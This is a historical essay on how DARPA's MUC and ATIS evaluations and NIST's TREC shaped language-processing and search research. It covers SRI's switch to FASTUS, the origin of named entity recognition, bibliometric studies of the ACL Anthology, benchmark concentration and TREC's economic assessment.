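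Speed mattered mostly because it let the team test more often. The organisers supplied scoring software and 1,300 training texts with answers. One run over all the texts would have taken nearly 20 days at TACITUS's pace, while FASTUS needed about two and a half hours of processor time. Appelt, Bear and colleagues plotted the F-measure against the date in *SRI International FASTUS System MUC-4 Test Results and Analysis*. On 6 May 1992 the system had 8% recall and 42% precision on messages the team had held back. By early on 1 June it had 44% recall and 57% precision. In the official test it scored 44% and 55%, for an F-measure of 48.9 out of 100. Only General Electric's system, which the company had been developing for years, did significantly better.

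Some of the improvements had little to do with language. The team found that FASTUS should discard a template with more than 100 victims only if the number was divisible by 100, because a round figure such as "70,000 peasants" is probably a vague remark, while 307 dead in an airliner is an event. Another setting made FASTUS choose any likely organisation in the article as the perpetrator, whatever the text said. In tests, this setting made no difference to the score. The developers were so surprised that they distrusted their test, but if the result was right, a system could score equally well without understanding who was accused.

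SRI's change of system is the best-documented case of steering at MUC. The same people abandoned a method they had spent years on and explained why within months. They wrote that the problems they had bypassed were still there, and that competitive evaluations "force everyone to deal with the easiest problems first", so they were not rejecting the old method as wrong about language. The idea behind the new system predated MUC, since Kenneth Church had argued for finite-state processing in 1980, but the evaluation gave SRI a reason to use it and a quick way to find out that it worked. Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues (1995) later claimed in *SRI International FASTUS system MUC-6 test results and analysis* that the performance at MUC-4 had helped to show that such methods were viable for restricted tasks.

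At MUC-3, none of the systems that relied purely on statistics or hand-written patterns did as well as the best systems that parsed. Sundheim tentatively concluded that robust parsing had more long-term promise. The leading systems could all use fragments when they failed to parse a whole sentence, and she counted the Massachusetts system that had impressed SRI among the parsers. Shallow methods probably spread less because of the rankings than because of the short schedule. A team with a few months, a large set of answers and an automatic scorer gains a lot from a system that it can run every few hours.

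### The meeting of December 1993

MUC-5 made it clear how much task-specific work the evaluations required. For a report on a new golf-club factory in Taiwan, a system had to record the product both in words and as a two-digit industry code. It also had to infer that one partner owned 10% of the company, because the article gave only the others' shares, 75% and 15%. Most teams spent six months on the task, and a few contractors spent much longer. Grishman and Sundheim report doubts about whether many applications could justify so much work for the scores systems achieved. Much of the work was also useless for any other task, and systems were moving towards local pattern matching.

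In December 1993 DARPA brought together seven researchers and six government representatives to plan the next round. Ralph Grishman of New York University (NYU) chaired the committee, and Jerry Hobbs of SRI was a member. The committee agreed on three goals: to demonstrate extraction components that were useful right away and did not depend on the subject, to make systems easier to move to a new subject, and to encourage "deeper understanding".

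Named entity recognition came from the goal of immediate usefulness. A system had to mark every name of a person, organisation or place in a text, and the final version of the task added dates, times, sums of money and percentages. A list of known surnames is not enough for this, because in one article about advertising agencies "Martin Puris" is a person but "Ammirati & Puris" is a company.

To encourage portability, the committee went back to a small template, which it nicknamed "mini-MUC", and announced the subject only a month before the test. It also standardised the lowest-level forms, those for people and organisations, so that a team could write that part of its program once and reuse it. Filling in these forms became a separate task called "template element", and the older kind of task, which covered a particular class of events, became known as "scenario template".

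DARPA pressed for deeper understanding, and the committee proposed three tests of what happened inside a system. The coreference test measured whether a system could link expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Mr. James", "he" and "his". The word-sense disambiguation test measured whether it could identify which meaning of a word the writer intended, and the predicate-argument structure test measured whether it could work out who did what to whom in every sentence. The committee knew it was making assumptions about how a program should understand language, and that these tests might turn out to be irrelevant.

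In spring 1994 volunteers tried the three new tasks by hand on a short newspaper article. For word senses they used WordNet, an electronic dictionary of meanings, and found some of its distinctions too fine to apply consistently. For predicate-argument structure, almost every construction beyond the simplest clauses raised a new question that the whole group had to settle. Coreference also caused trouble, but the committee thought it could fix the problems by dropping relations such as part-whole. At a meeting in June 1994 it kept coreference and put the other two tasks aside.

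Besides citing the difficulty of annotation, Grishman and Sundheim say that most extraction systems did not build full predicate-argument structures, and that word senses mattered little when a system worked on one narrow subject. This reasoning is sensible for a committee with limited time, but it is partly circular. The committee had wanted these tests because systems were becoming shallow, and it dropped two of them partly because shallow systems did not need the abilities they measured. Research on word senses continued and later had its own evaluation series, SENSEVAL.

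### What happened at MUC-6

Sixteen groups took part in the MUC-6 evaluation in September 1995. The event task was about executives who started or left jobs. Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* compares the systems with two people who prepared answers independently.

| Task | Groups | System results | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 15 | Best F 96.4 | F 96.7 |
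| Coreference | 7 | Five groups at 51–63% recall, 62–72% precision | 80% recall, 82% precision |
| Template element | 11 | Best F about 80 | F 93.1 |
| Scenario template | 9 | Best F 56.4 | About 83% |

In the named entity task, half of the systems scored above 90. The test was small and fairly easy, with only 30 articles, all from the *Wall Street Journal*, and capital letters to help identify names. When SRA ran its system, which was the best, on an all-capitals version of the test, recall fell from 96% to 85% and precision from 97% to 89%.

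Even so, the result met the goal of immediate usefulness. It is weaker evidence that the campaign created the ability to find names. Sundheim wrote that the scores mainly documented what people already strongly suspected, and that companies were already selling products that could find such names. Teams had been finding names since the first rounds, because names fill so many slots. The committee's contribution was to separate name-finding from the rest of the task, define it and show how well it worked.

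The evidence on portability is also fairly good. After one month of preparation, the best system achieved an F of 56.4, within the range of top scores on the four MUC-5 tasks (49.2 to 60.1). However, the new template was deliberately simpler, and nobody had found a satisfactory way to compare the difficulty of the tasks.

The effort to encourage deeper understanding was less successful. Most of the work on coreference went into defining the task. Some groups reported that matching names with their shortened forms would alone find about 30% of the links, at around 90% precision, so a system could earn a respectable part of its score without much understanding.

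The portability goal also worked against deeper understanding. Grishman's group at NYU had always begun with a full grammatical analysis, an approach dating from his work there with the linguist Naomi Sager around 1970. In *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction*, Grishman (2025) explains that the group gave up this approach for MUC-6 because its parser was too slow for the month it had to prepare. The parser handled only a few sentences a minute, which allowed one or at best two runs a day over the training texts. The group studied FASTUS closely and replaced the parser with sets of patterns. Grishman chaired the committee that had set the deadline, and the committee had wanted to encourage deeper methods.

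NYU scored 47% recall and 70% precision on the event task, the same figures Sundheim gives for the best system. Grishman claims little credit for the design, which others had already shown to work, and suggests that perhaps his group "just stayed up late a few more nights". Sheffield, Durham and Manitoba did not adopt the design and still parsed whole sentences at MUC-6.

### Extraction before MUC

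Grishman and Sundheim credit the evaluations with shaping research in information extraction, but both ran them, and Grishman also competed in them. He repeats the claim in a 2025 lecture, but the lecture reprints long passages from his 1990s papers, so it adds little independent support.

The basic idea was older. In 1958 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed identifying the typical statements of a scientific field and mapping articles onto them. At NYU, Sager's group turned hospital discharge summaries into tables that were in effect templates, with columns for the type of test, the part of the body and the finding. The Naval Research Laboratory noticed that equipment failures resembled illnesses and asked the group to do the same for reports of equipment failures on ships. By 1982, Gerald DeJong had published on a system for news stories. Gaizauskas and Wilks (1998), in *Information extraction*,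 trace the area to AI work of the 1960s and 1970s, and Cunningham (2004), in *Information Extraction, Automatic*, found the term "fact extraction" in use in the 1960s.

So the capability existed before MUC, and the Navy may have picked work that was already growing. But each project had its own subject and form of output, and Grishman recalls so little comparison between systems that it was hard to tell whether anyone was making progress. Cunningham, who was not one of the organisers, says that no formal and widely accepted definition of information extraction existed before the MUC work. By the last conference, MUC-7 in 1998, there was such a definition. It consisted of the four tasks from MUC-6 and a fifth on relations, such as who works for whom.

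NYU offers a rough comparison between research inside and outside the campaign. When DARPA's money arrived in the mid-1980s, Sager kept working on medical texts with funding from the National Science Foundation and the Library of Medicine, and the university formed a new group under Grishman for the DARPA work. Without DARPA, extraction research would probably have continued at NYU, but on hospital records instead of terrorism and joint ventures. Grishman's group both took the test and received DARPA's money, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The group's change of method in 1995 is easier to attribute to the test, because the group had kept parsing through years of DARPA funding and, when it changed, cited speed and the one-month limit.

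The campaign did less for overall performance on its central task. The best F-score on events was about 60 in 1993 and about 56 in 1995, and in 2004 Cunningham still thought that systems struggled to get much above 60. Part of the reason may be that the organisers kept changing the subject area and gave participants less time to prepare.

### The later life of the named entity

Sekine's *Named Entity* dates the term to MUC-6. Organisers of other evaluations soon borrowed the task. A related US evaluation in 1996 applied it to other languages, and a Japanese project called IREX added a category for things such as book titles and products. In 2002 and 2003 the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) used it for Spanish, Dutch, English and German. DARPA's funding cannot directly explain why groups in Japan and Europe chose this task. It was practical for them because people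 can mark names quickly and mostly agree about them, and almost any application that deals with news needs names.

The 2003 round, CoNLL's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, also required systems to have a machine-learning component, whereas most early name finders relied on hand-written rules and dictionaries. It supplied English and German newspaper text in which people had marked persons, organisations, places and other names. Sixteen systems took part. The same system had the best F in both languages, 88.8 for English and 72.4 for German, but it found only 64% of the German names. A simple program that marked only names it had seen in the training text scored 59.6 for English and 30.3 for German. The English result cannot be compared with SRA's 96.4 in 1995, because the texts and categories were different.

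Meanwhile the US government had replaced MUC with Automatic Content Extraction (ACE, 1999 to 2008). ACE combined name finding with coreference, so systems had to identify every name, description and pronoun in an article that referred to the same person. It added categories for facilities and for places that act as political bodies, such as France, and by 2005 it covered 33 types of event. Unlike MUC, ACE released its results only to participants, which Cunningham thought made it much less useful to everyone else. From 2009 another series required systems to decide which of several people called Jack Smith an article referred to, by linking the name to an entry in a database.

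Researchers kept using the short list of categories even though it was too limited for some purposes. Sekine notes that a system for news of disease outbreaks needs a category for disease names, and one for biology needs categories for genes and proteins. He drew up a scheme of 200 categories and applied it to 30 days of Japanese newspaper articles, but found it hard to keep the labels consistent, and some categories had few examples to learn from. The existing categories were much easier to work with. Named entity recognition became, in his words, "the experimental sandbox" for many kinds of machine learning, including methods that weren't specific to names.

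In *Twenty-five years of information extraction*, Grishman (2019) traces the move from hand-written rules to neural networks and connects it both to the government's evaluations and to wider advances in language processing. In his 2025 lecture he still counts named entities, coreference, relations and events as the classic tasks of the field, and says that large language models have changed the field in promising ways. A general-purpose model can now mark names when given a plain written instruction, so developers who need the names of people, companies and places often have no reason to build a separate system. For specialised names, such as those of genes or chemicals, developers still have to decide what counts as a name and collect examples for checking the model's answers, much as the volunteers did for MUC-6 in the winter of 1994–95.

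## Publication records: where researchers went during and after the DARPA evaluations

SRI's switch to FASTUS shows that an evaluation could change what one laboratory built. To find out whether a whole field changed direction, researchers have looked at what thousands of people published. Computational linguistics has an unusually complete publication record because the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps a public archive, the ACL Anthology, of papers from its journal and the field's main conferences and workshops.

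*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2012) used this archive to track how authors moved between subjects from 1980 to 2008. It concludes that the government evaluations of 1989–94 brought new researchers into the field and formed a bridge from older linguistic work to modern probabilistic methods. There is evidence of a bridge, but it looks narrower than the paper suggests, and the apparent influx of new researchers depends heavily on which papers the archive includes.

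### Sorting the papers and the years

The archive held about 13,000 papers by some 11,000 authors. Anderson and colleagues dropped papers from before 1980, when there were too few to analyse. They ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. One group contained "flight", "spoken" and "utterances", and another "template", "slot" and "fill". The model produced 100 unlabelled groups, which two senior researchers named. They discarded 27 that had no real subject, such as lists of pronouns or suffixes, which left 73 topics. A paper belonged to a topic if the model attributed at least a tenth of the paper to it. Most papers had one or two topics.

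For each year, the team made a table of how many people had published on both topics in every possible pair. Suppose 30 people published on both speech recognition and air travel questions in 1991, and 28 did in 1992, while almost nobody in either year published on both speech recognition and formal grammar. The tables for those two years would look alike. The team calculated how closely each year's table matched every other year's, then used a clustering program to group the years that matched best.

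It found four periods. From 1980 to 1988, stable communities worked on language understanding, parsing, dialogue and formal grammars. The second period, from 1989 to 1994, covered the MUC and ATIS evaluations. From 1995 to 2001, no year closely resembled any other. After 2002, the field became stable again, with many people working on statistical translation, sentiment analysis and similar subjects.

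In ATIS, DARPA's test with spoken questions about flights, a system had to find the answer in a database of schedules and fares. To answer "show me the cheapest morning flight from Boston to Denver", it had to recognise the words, work out that "cheapest" was about the fare and "morning" about the departure time, and turn the request into a database query. The task therefore needed both speech engineers and people who worked on grammar and meaning. DARPA held evaluations every year from 1990 to 1994. Participants described their systems at its Speech and Natural Language Workshops, which ran from 1989 to 1994 and were meant to bring the two communities together.

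The second period matches the dates of these workshops better than those of MUC. The clustering program ended the period in 1994, when ATIS and the workshops stopped, but MUC continued until 1998.

### Where the authors went

Anderson and colleagues measured the flow of researchers from one topic to another by counting the people who published on the first topic in one three-year window and on the second in the next. They grouped topics that gained and lost authors at about the same times, which gave nine clusters. They labelled one cluster "Government"; it consisted of MUC-style extraction, ATIS and speech recognition.

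Authors moved into the government topics around 1989, and by 1992–94 these topics dominated the field. The largest flow between 1989–91 and 1992–94 averaged 19.6 authors per pair of topics and most likely represents people who stayed within the government cluster. The next largest flow averaged only 3.1. A smaller number of MUC authors began to publish on topics in the "Probabilistic Methods" cluster. Later in the 1990s, another cluster formed around tasks in which a program learns from examples that linguists have labelled. Named entity recognition was the first of these tasks, and the people who published on it had worked on MUC.

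These movements are the main evidence for the bridge, and they agree with the design records on named entities. But the label "Probabilistic Methods" overstates the first step. In the early 1990s, MUC authors moved into evaluation metrics and experimental method. The program clustered these topics with statistical parsing because authors entered and left them at similar times. A MUC participant who wrote a paper about recall and precision would count as having moved to probabilistic methods, even if the system in the paper used hand-written rules.

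Anderson and colleagues also measured how many people stayed in the field. For consecutive three-year periods, they divided the number of authors who published in both by the number who published in either. If 100 people published in the first period, 120 in the second, and 60 in both, the overlap would be 60/160, or 0.375. The team counted only authors with at least ten papers, but found a similar trend without this restriction. The overlap was fairly low in the 1980s, jumped during the evaluations, and fell when they ended, though not to its earlier level. It was highest after 2002.

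Newcomers lower this measure even when nobody leaves. If all 100 authors from one period stay and another 100 join them, the overlap is only 0.5. The jump is therefore more impressive than it first appears, because many new people were arriving at the time. But DARPA strongly encouraged its grantees to take part in the workshops, and only entrants could attend MUC. A team with several years of funding would keep publishing for as long as the grant lasted, so part of the jump may reflect the length of DARPA's contracts.

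Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech recognition researchers. After the evaluations ended, 16 of the 25 never published at an ACL conference again. The other 9 stayed, mostly by moving from speech to work on text. The paper concludes that "a large percentage" remained, but the share was 36%. The true figure for all the speech researchers who arrived that year was probably lower, because the team ranked authors by total papers up to 2008, and people who stayed had more years to write them.

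### The workshop papers in the archive

Few of these speech researchers can have been new to research in 1989. The speech groups at BBN and Carnegie Mellon, for example, went back to the 1970s. Many of the researchers appear in the archive from 1989 because it includes the proceedings of DARPA's workshops. The 16 who "left" may have kept publishing at speech and engineering conferences that the archive does not cover. The most typical words of the ATIS topic include "darpa" and "workshop", so the topic model was partly detecting where people had presented a paper.

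Anderson and colleagues do not report whether 1989–94 still stands out when the workshop and MUC papers are removed. They also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 9 out of 25 is high or low. They could have compared DARPA-funded laboratories with others that worked on the same subjects, or checked how many of the prolific newcomers of 1985 or 1996 were still publishing six years later.

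Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, because data and computing power were also growing in those years. The rise in overlap after 2002 also has several possible causes. Anderson and colleagues suggest that government or industry funding may explain it.

The sudden end of the second period is better evidence that DARPA steered researchers. Once ATIS and the workshops stopped, researchers largely stopped publishing on the government topics in ACL venues, and many of the speech researchers left those venues. A more gradual decline would have been more likely if the campaigns had only drawn attention to work that people would have done there anyway. However, DARPA may have mainly changed where speech researchers presented their work and whom they met.

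### Statistical work before 1989

An earlier study of the same archive raises a problem for the idea that the evaluations acted as a bridge. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) estimated each topic's share of the papers published each year from 1978 to 2006. Work on probabilistic models began to rise around 1988, a year before the MUC and ATIS period and only a year after DARPA's first small speech test.

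Hall and colleagues examined the ten 1988 papers most strongly associated with probabilistic models and classification. Six were about speech or were written by people who had published on speech recognition. These included Church's paper on the part-of-speech program he wrote at AT&T and an IBM paper proposing a statistical approach to translation. Hall and colleagues infer that speech researchers played an important part in bringing statistical methods to computational linguistics. This supports one part of the later paper's argument, since DARPA's workshops put many more speech researchers in contact with people who worked on text. But the first speech researchers to bring these methods to text did so without the workshops and, in AT&T's case, without DARPA's money. Liberman's explanation, that scored tests favour methods which always produce a best guess, could therefore explain how far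 the methods spread but not why these researchers first applied them to text.

The two studies also draw different conclusions about the speech researchers, although Jurafsky worked on both. Hall and colleagues found a huge spike in speech recognition papers in exactly the years of the DARPA workshops. The archive contained more speech research after 1995 than before 1989, but they concluded that the ACL community had not succeeded in attracting the subject. The 2012 paper emphasises the minority who stayed. Both interpretations fit the data. The second is more relevant to steering research if those few people had an unusual influence on their new colleagues, but neither study measured that influence.

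Research on meaning shows a different pattern. Hall and colleagues combined all the topics concerned with semantics and found a steep decline between 1978 and 2001. The decline was already under way in the early 1980s, so the evaluations cannot have started it. They did not reverse it either, even though the combined topics included MUC's information extraction.

The same study provides an early check on whether the field narrowed. Hall and colleagues measured the breadth of each conference by its topic entropy,

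H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the conference's papers on each topic. With logarithms to base 2, a conference that divides its papers evenly among 16 topics scores 4, and one that divides them among 32 topics scores 5. The ACL's own conference began with a fairly narrow focus and broadened in the 1990s until it was nearly as broad as COLING, the field's traditionally broadest meeting. It then narrowed again from the late 1990s. So the years of the DARPA evaluations and those just after them do not show a loss of variety in subjects. Researchers could still have been applying fewer methods to more subjects, and topic entropy says little about that.

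### Fewer datasets

Later studies of narrowing mostly concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a published dataset with a metric that anyone can use to score a system. Unlike an evaluation campaign, it usually has no rounds and no organiser to run the test, and its test data are often public.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Their source was Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded papers, datasets and results. For each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use all the available datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. If a task has n datasets, the i-th dataset has xᵢ uses and the average number of uses is x̄,

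G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In a task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, the differences between all ordered pairs add up to 360. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, so G is 0.45. The study multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets, which gives 0.60, also the median across tasks in 2020.

After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration increased over the five years, with the coefficient rising by 0.113. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks. Only about 7% of the papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose.

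The trend was weaker in language processing, and it reversed in some versions of the analysis. Language researchers also made more of their own datasets. This makes it harder to blame the DARPA campaigns for the trend, because they had been most active in language processing. Koch and colleagues suggest that language data may be easier to collect and label.

Researchers concentrate on a few datasets partly by choice, because they need shared material to compare results. Some datasets are also too expensive for most groups to make. A community can try many methods on one dataset, as speech researchers did with Resource Management, so the study doesn't show whether researchers were also exploring fewer ideas.

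### One dominant method

The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that DARPA's testing prepared the way for a single approach, deep learning, to take over AI research. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn from large amounts of data. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, searched archives and counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published at 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. Papers on deep learning surged in 2013. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share shrank because the field as a whole was growing quickly.

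Their explanation starts with DARPA. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed judging researchers by how accurately their systems handled unseen data, and draft test procedures from that December are consistent with this. By Koch and Peterson's account, BBN's statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon in the first test, in 1987, and won decisively the following year. These results settled a dispute between the two approaches that had gone on for years. As publication came to depend on getting the best score, researchers' safest choice was to make small improvements to the leading method. Other qualities, such as needing little data or being easy to explain, counted for less.

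Some of this history needs correcting. The laboratories used different scoring programs in March 1987, so a narrow win in that round is weak evidence that the winner's system was better. Koch and Peterson write that the winner would get the grant, but Wayne listed ten funded groups in 1991. Part of their account of speech recognition comes from Liberman, so that part does not independently confirm his account.

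The larger problem is that about 25 years passed between the first test and the surge in deep learning. During that time, machine-learning researchers used benchmarks but still pursued decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this variety and attribute it to peer review and theory, which still rewarded other qualities, and to limited data and computing power, which kept the methods close in accuracy. Benchmarking was therefore at most one of several conditions for the surge in deep learning.

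The turning point came in 2012 in a competition to recognise objects in photographs from a dataset called ImageNet. A neural network named AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but its builders trained it on graphics cards and made it far larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters. The advantage of size came from graphics cards and ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images, and benchmarks made it visible. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats 2013 as the first year of the shift. Koch and Peterson give much of the credit to hardware and data, and to companies such as Google and Facebook that had plenty of both.

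Defenders of benchmarks can point to the same event. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet the community might have taken many more years to accept it. If so, a public test helped an unpopular method gain acceptance, as the DARPA tests apparently did for statistical speech recognition. This is consistent with Koch and Peterson, because a test can help one outsider win and then make it harder for the next, particularly one whose method needs years of work before it scores well. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many of the ethical criticisms of benchmarks but still counts them as a successful driver of progress, even though researchers ignored the usual statistical advice to lock test data away.

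*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* offers a version of the narrowing argument that fits the timing better. It argues that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other, because benchmarks rewarded what deep learning did best and deep learning's opacity made research harder to judge in any other way. On this view, benchmarks became dominant partly because deep learning succeeded.

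### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent writing on narrowing repeats the argument without testing it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) restates it in a review of problems with evaluation. *Position* (2026), an essay on what machine-learning researchers should value, cites the argument alongside evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set. Unreliable rankings may steer researchers away from methods that were no worse than the winner.

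Koch and Peterson predicted that other sciences would adopt the same habits along with deep learning. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains of science. Use of linear and logistic regression, older methods that scientists often use to explain what influences an outcome, stagnated or grew more slowly than overall output, though logistic regression remains well established in medicine. This fits the prediction, but the pattern would look much the same if scientists had adopted deep learning because it solved their problems. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare fields that had benchmarks with fields that did not.

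Recent evidence suggests that the companies building the largest models highlight a wide range of benchmarks rather than concentrating on a few. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in only one release. Many developers shared a few tests, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The study used public announcements, where companies choose results that flatter their products, so its figures are not comparable with those from research papers in 2015–20. The figures also measure only the variety of tests, and developers can use hundreds of tests while all building much the same kind of model.

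The study also found that about 44% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry, 39% at universities and 0.4% in government. In 1987 DARPA could give a small field its main test, but an agency that publishes a benchmark today competes with hundreds of others for developers' attention. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, suggest choosing new benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its existing scores. They are writing about AI systems that do scientific research, but the advice would also suit a sponsor who wants to draw developers towards something they are not already working on.

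## Surveys and score histories: what TREC did for search research

Publication records show which subjects researchers worked on, but not whether their systems improved or what the research would have cost without the campaigns. For TREC, NIST's text search evaluation, there is evidence on both questions. NIST hired a research institute, RTI International, to estimate TREC's economic value. For the resulting report, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) asked researchers what TREC had been worth to them. Other researchers have compared search scores over many years on the same test material.

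### How TREC scores a search system

A TREC test collection consists of documents, topics and relevance judgments, which record the documents that count as correct answers to each topic.

Harman, in *The First Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, argued that the existing collections were too small to show how a system would perform in real use. The Cranfield collection had 1,400 documents, and the largest one in common use had about 12,000. TREC's had about 750,000. (Rowe and colleagues call this an increase of more than 80-fold, but by their own figures it is about 62-fold.)

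The small collections had also made companies wary. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, who led the SMART search project at Cornell University, tried to persuade the online search company DIALOG to adopt his statistical methods. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had evaluated the methods on a large collection.

A topic describes what someone wants to know, and each group decides how to turn it into a query. One early topic was government assistance to Airbus. A relevant document has to discuss help from the French, German, British or Spanish government, or a trade dispute with an American aircraft maker or the US government over subsidies. An article about a new Airbus model would not count.

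TREC began with two tasks. In the ad hoc task, groups received 50 new topics and searched a collection they already had, much as a researcher uses a library. In the routing task, they received the topics in advance and searched new documents. Sources give different numbers of groups for the first TREC because groups could enter one task or both. Of the 25 groups, 18 entered the ad hoc task and 16 the routing task, so at least nine entered both.

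Nobody could read 750,000 documents for each topic, so NIST used pooling, a method that Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. NIST took the top 100 documents for each topic from each submitted run (one system's results for all the topics), merged them and removed duplicates. An assessor then read the whole pool. Voorhees and Harman report in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)* that pools averaged about 1,500 documents per topic. NIST treated every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

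Most TREC tasks use average precision, which combines recall and precision for a ranked list. At each rank where a relevant document appears, the scorer works out the precision so far, adds up these figures and divides by the number of known relevant documents:

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k)

Here R is the number of known relevant documents, P(k) is the share of the top k documents that are relevant, and the sum covers only the ranks where a relevant document appears.

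Suppose a topic has four known relevant documents. System A puts three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth.

| Rank of relevant document | Precision at that rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Not found | 0 |

System A's average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 0) / 4 = 0.54. System B finds all four relevant documents, but at ranks 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 + 4/6) / 4 = 0.53, slightly lower than A's, because a relevant document at the very top raises the score so much. TREC averages this score over all the topics to get mean average precision, the figure that search researchers usually report.

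### What researchers said TREC was worth

Rowe and colleagues compared the actual history with an imagined one in which nobody ran a programme like TREC. They concede that another agency might eventually have started one, but they found no public discussion of the idea in the early 1990s. Sparck Jones's plan for a large British test collection had failed in the 1970s for lack of money. The choice of comparison matters because if someone else had started a similar programme in, say, 1997, TREC's benefit would have been a five-year head start.

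The first method considered for the study was asking researchers how much labour TREC had saved, but in preliminary interviews they found this hard to answer. Some, particularly in companies, said that they could not have done their research without TREC's resources and would probably have chosen different research paths. This is direct testimony that TREC steered research, but the study mentions it only to explain the change of method and does not report how many people said so.

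According to the study, Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was looking for someone who knew about search around 1994. A colleague pointed him to a paper that William Cooper, a recently retired Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC. Brewer used Cooper's formula as the basis for the search engine Inktomi. He would surely have found some ranking formula without TREC, but perhaps not one already tested on a large collection.

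For the main survey, Rowe and colleagues sent invitations through TREC's own mailing list and that of the main professional society for search research. They received 404 responses and excluded 153 from people working outside the United States and 158 from people who did not identify their employer. Of the remaining 93 respondents, 61 worked at universities, 28 at companies and 4 at government or institutional laboratories. Most knew TREC well, and 77 had attended one of its workshops. Among those who had used the test collections, 85% called them very important to their research, while 55% of workshop attendees said the same of the workshops. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that people who had benefited from TREC were more likely to answer.

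To put a dollar value on the benefits, it used contingent valuation, a method that economists developed for things without a market price, such as clean air. The survey software calculated an amount and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much to the respondent's organisation:

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the yearly cost of joining the Linguistic Data Consortium, about $20,000 for a university or $200,000 for a company. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, and R is the share of them whose work the respondent knew. V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. P is a percentage that began at 50% and changed with each answer.

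For a four-person university group that had used TREC for ten years, and whose respondent knew everyone's work, the first amount would be about $3.1 million. If the respondent answered "yes", the software would raise P to 70% and the amount to about $4.3 million; if "no", it would lower P to 25% and the amount to about $1.7 million. The software kept asking until the answer changed.

Respondents did not have to pay anything, and Rowe and colleagues admit that the opening figure can influence people's final answers. The wording may also have raised the answers, because the question began by listing ways the organisation might have been worse off without TREC, such as spending more time "going down faulty paths".

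The reported benefits added up to $105 million. Rowe and colleagues raised the total to $153 million to account for organisations that had not responded, in proportion to their research spending. TREC had cost about $30 million, including travel and fees for participants. (The text gives TREC's own costs as $41.7 million, but the contributions it lists add up to about $29 million, which is the figure used in the calculation.) After discounting all the amounts by 7% a year, they calculated a return of $3.35 per dollar on the reported benefits alone and $5.07 when non-respondents were included.

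Most of that return depends on the answers of at most 28 company respondents, who accounted for $90 million of the $105 million. Universities and laboratories reported benefits of only $15 million, half of what TREC cost. The adjustment raises that to $27 million, so without the companies' answers the study would still have found that TREC cost more than it returned.

Respondents also credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. The study left this out when calculating the return because the estimates were so subjective. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told RTI that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections no longer kept up with the search companies' own.

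These self-reported benefits are reasonable evidence that researchers used TREC's materials and would have struggled to replace them, but we can learn little from them about how TREC affected the direction of research. Company respondents mostly estimated what it would have cost to reach the same quality in the same time without TREC. A company that would have built the same search engine without TREC, but at greater expense, would therefore report a large benefit.

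### Two score histories

Most of the evidence that TREC improved search comes from tests of Cornell's SMART system. Rowe and colleagues report that Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran newer versions of the system on the original 1992 collection and found average gains of 20–25% a year on the ad hoc task.

Voorhees and Harman describe a larger comparison, in which Cornell researchers ran the version of SMART from each of the first seven TRECs on all seven ad hoc tests. The 1998 version did much better than the 1992 version on every test. Effectiveness roughly doubled, so a search that had returned three good documents in the top ten would return about six with the 1998 version.

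Running old and new versions of SMART on the same tests separates improvements in the system from changes in topic difficulty. The official scores had fallen in the later rounds, partly because NIST had made the topics harder, so those scores alone did not show the improvement. The developers could have tuned later versions to the 1992 topics, since the answers were available by then, but the new version also beat the old one on the 1998 topics, which they could not have tuned it to.

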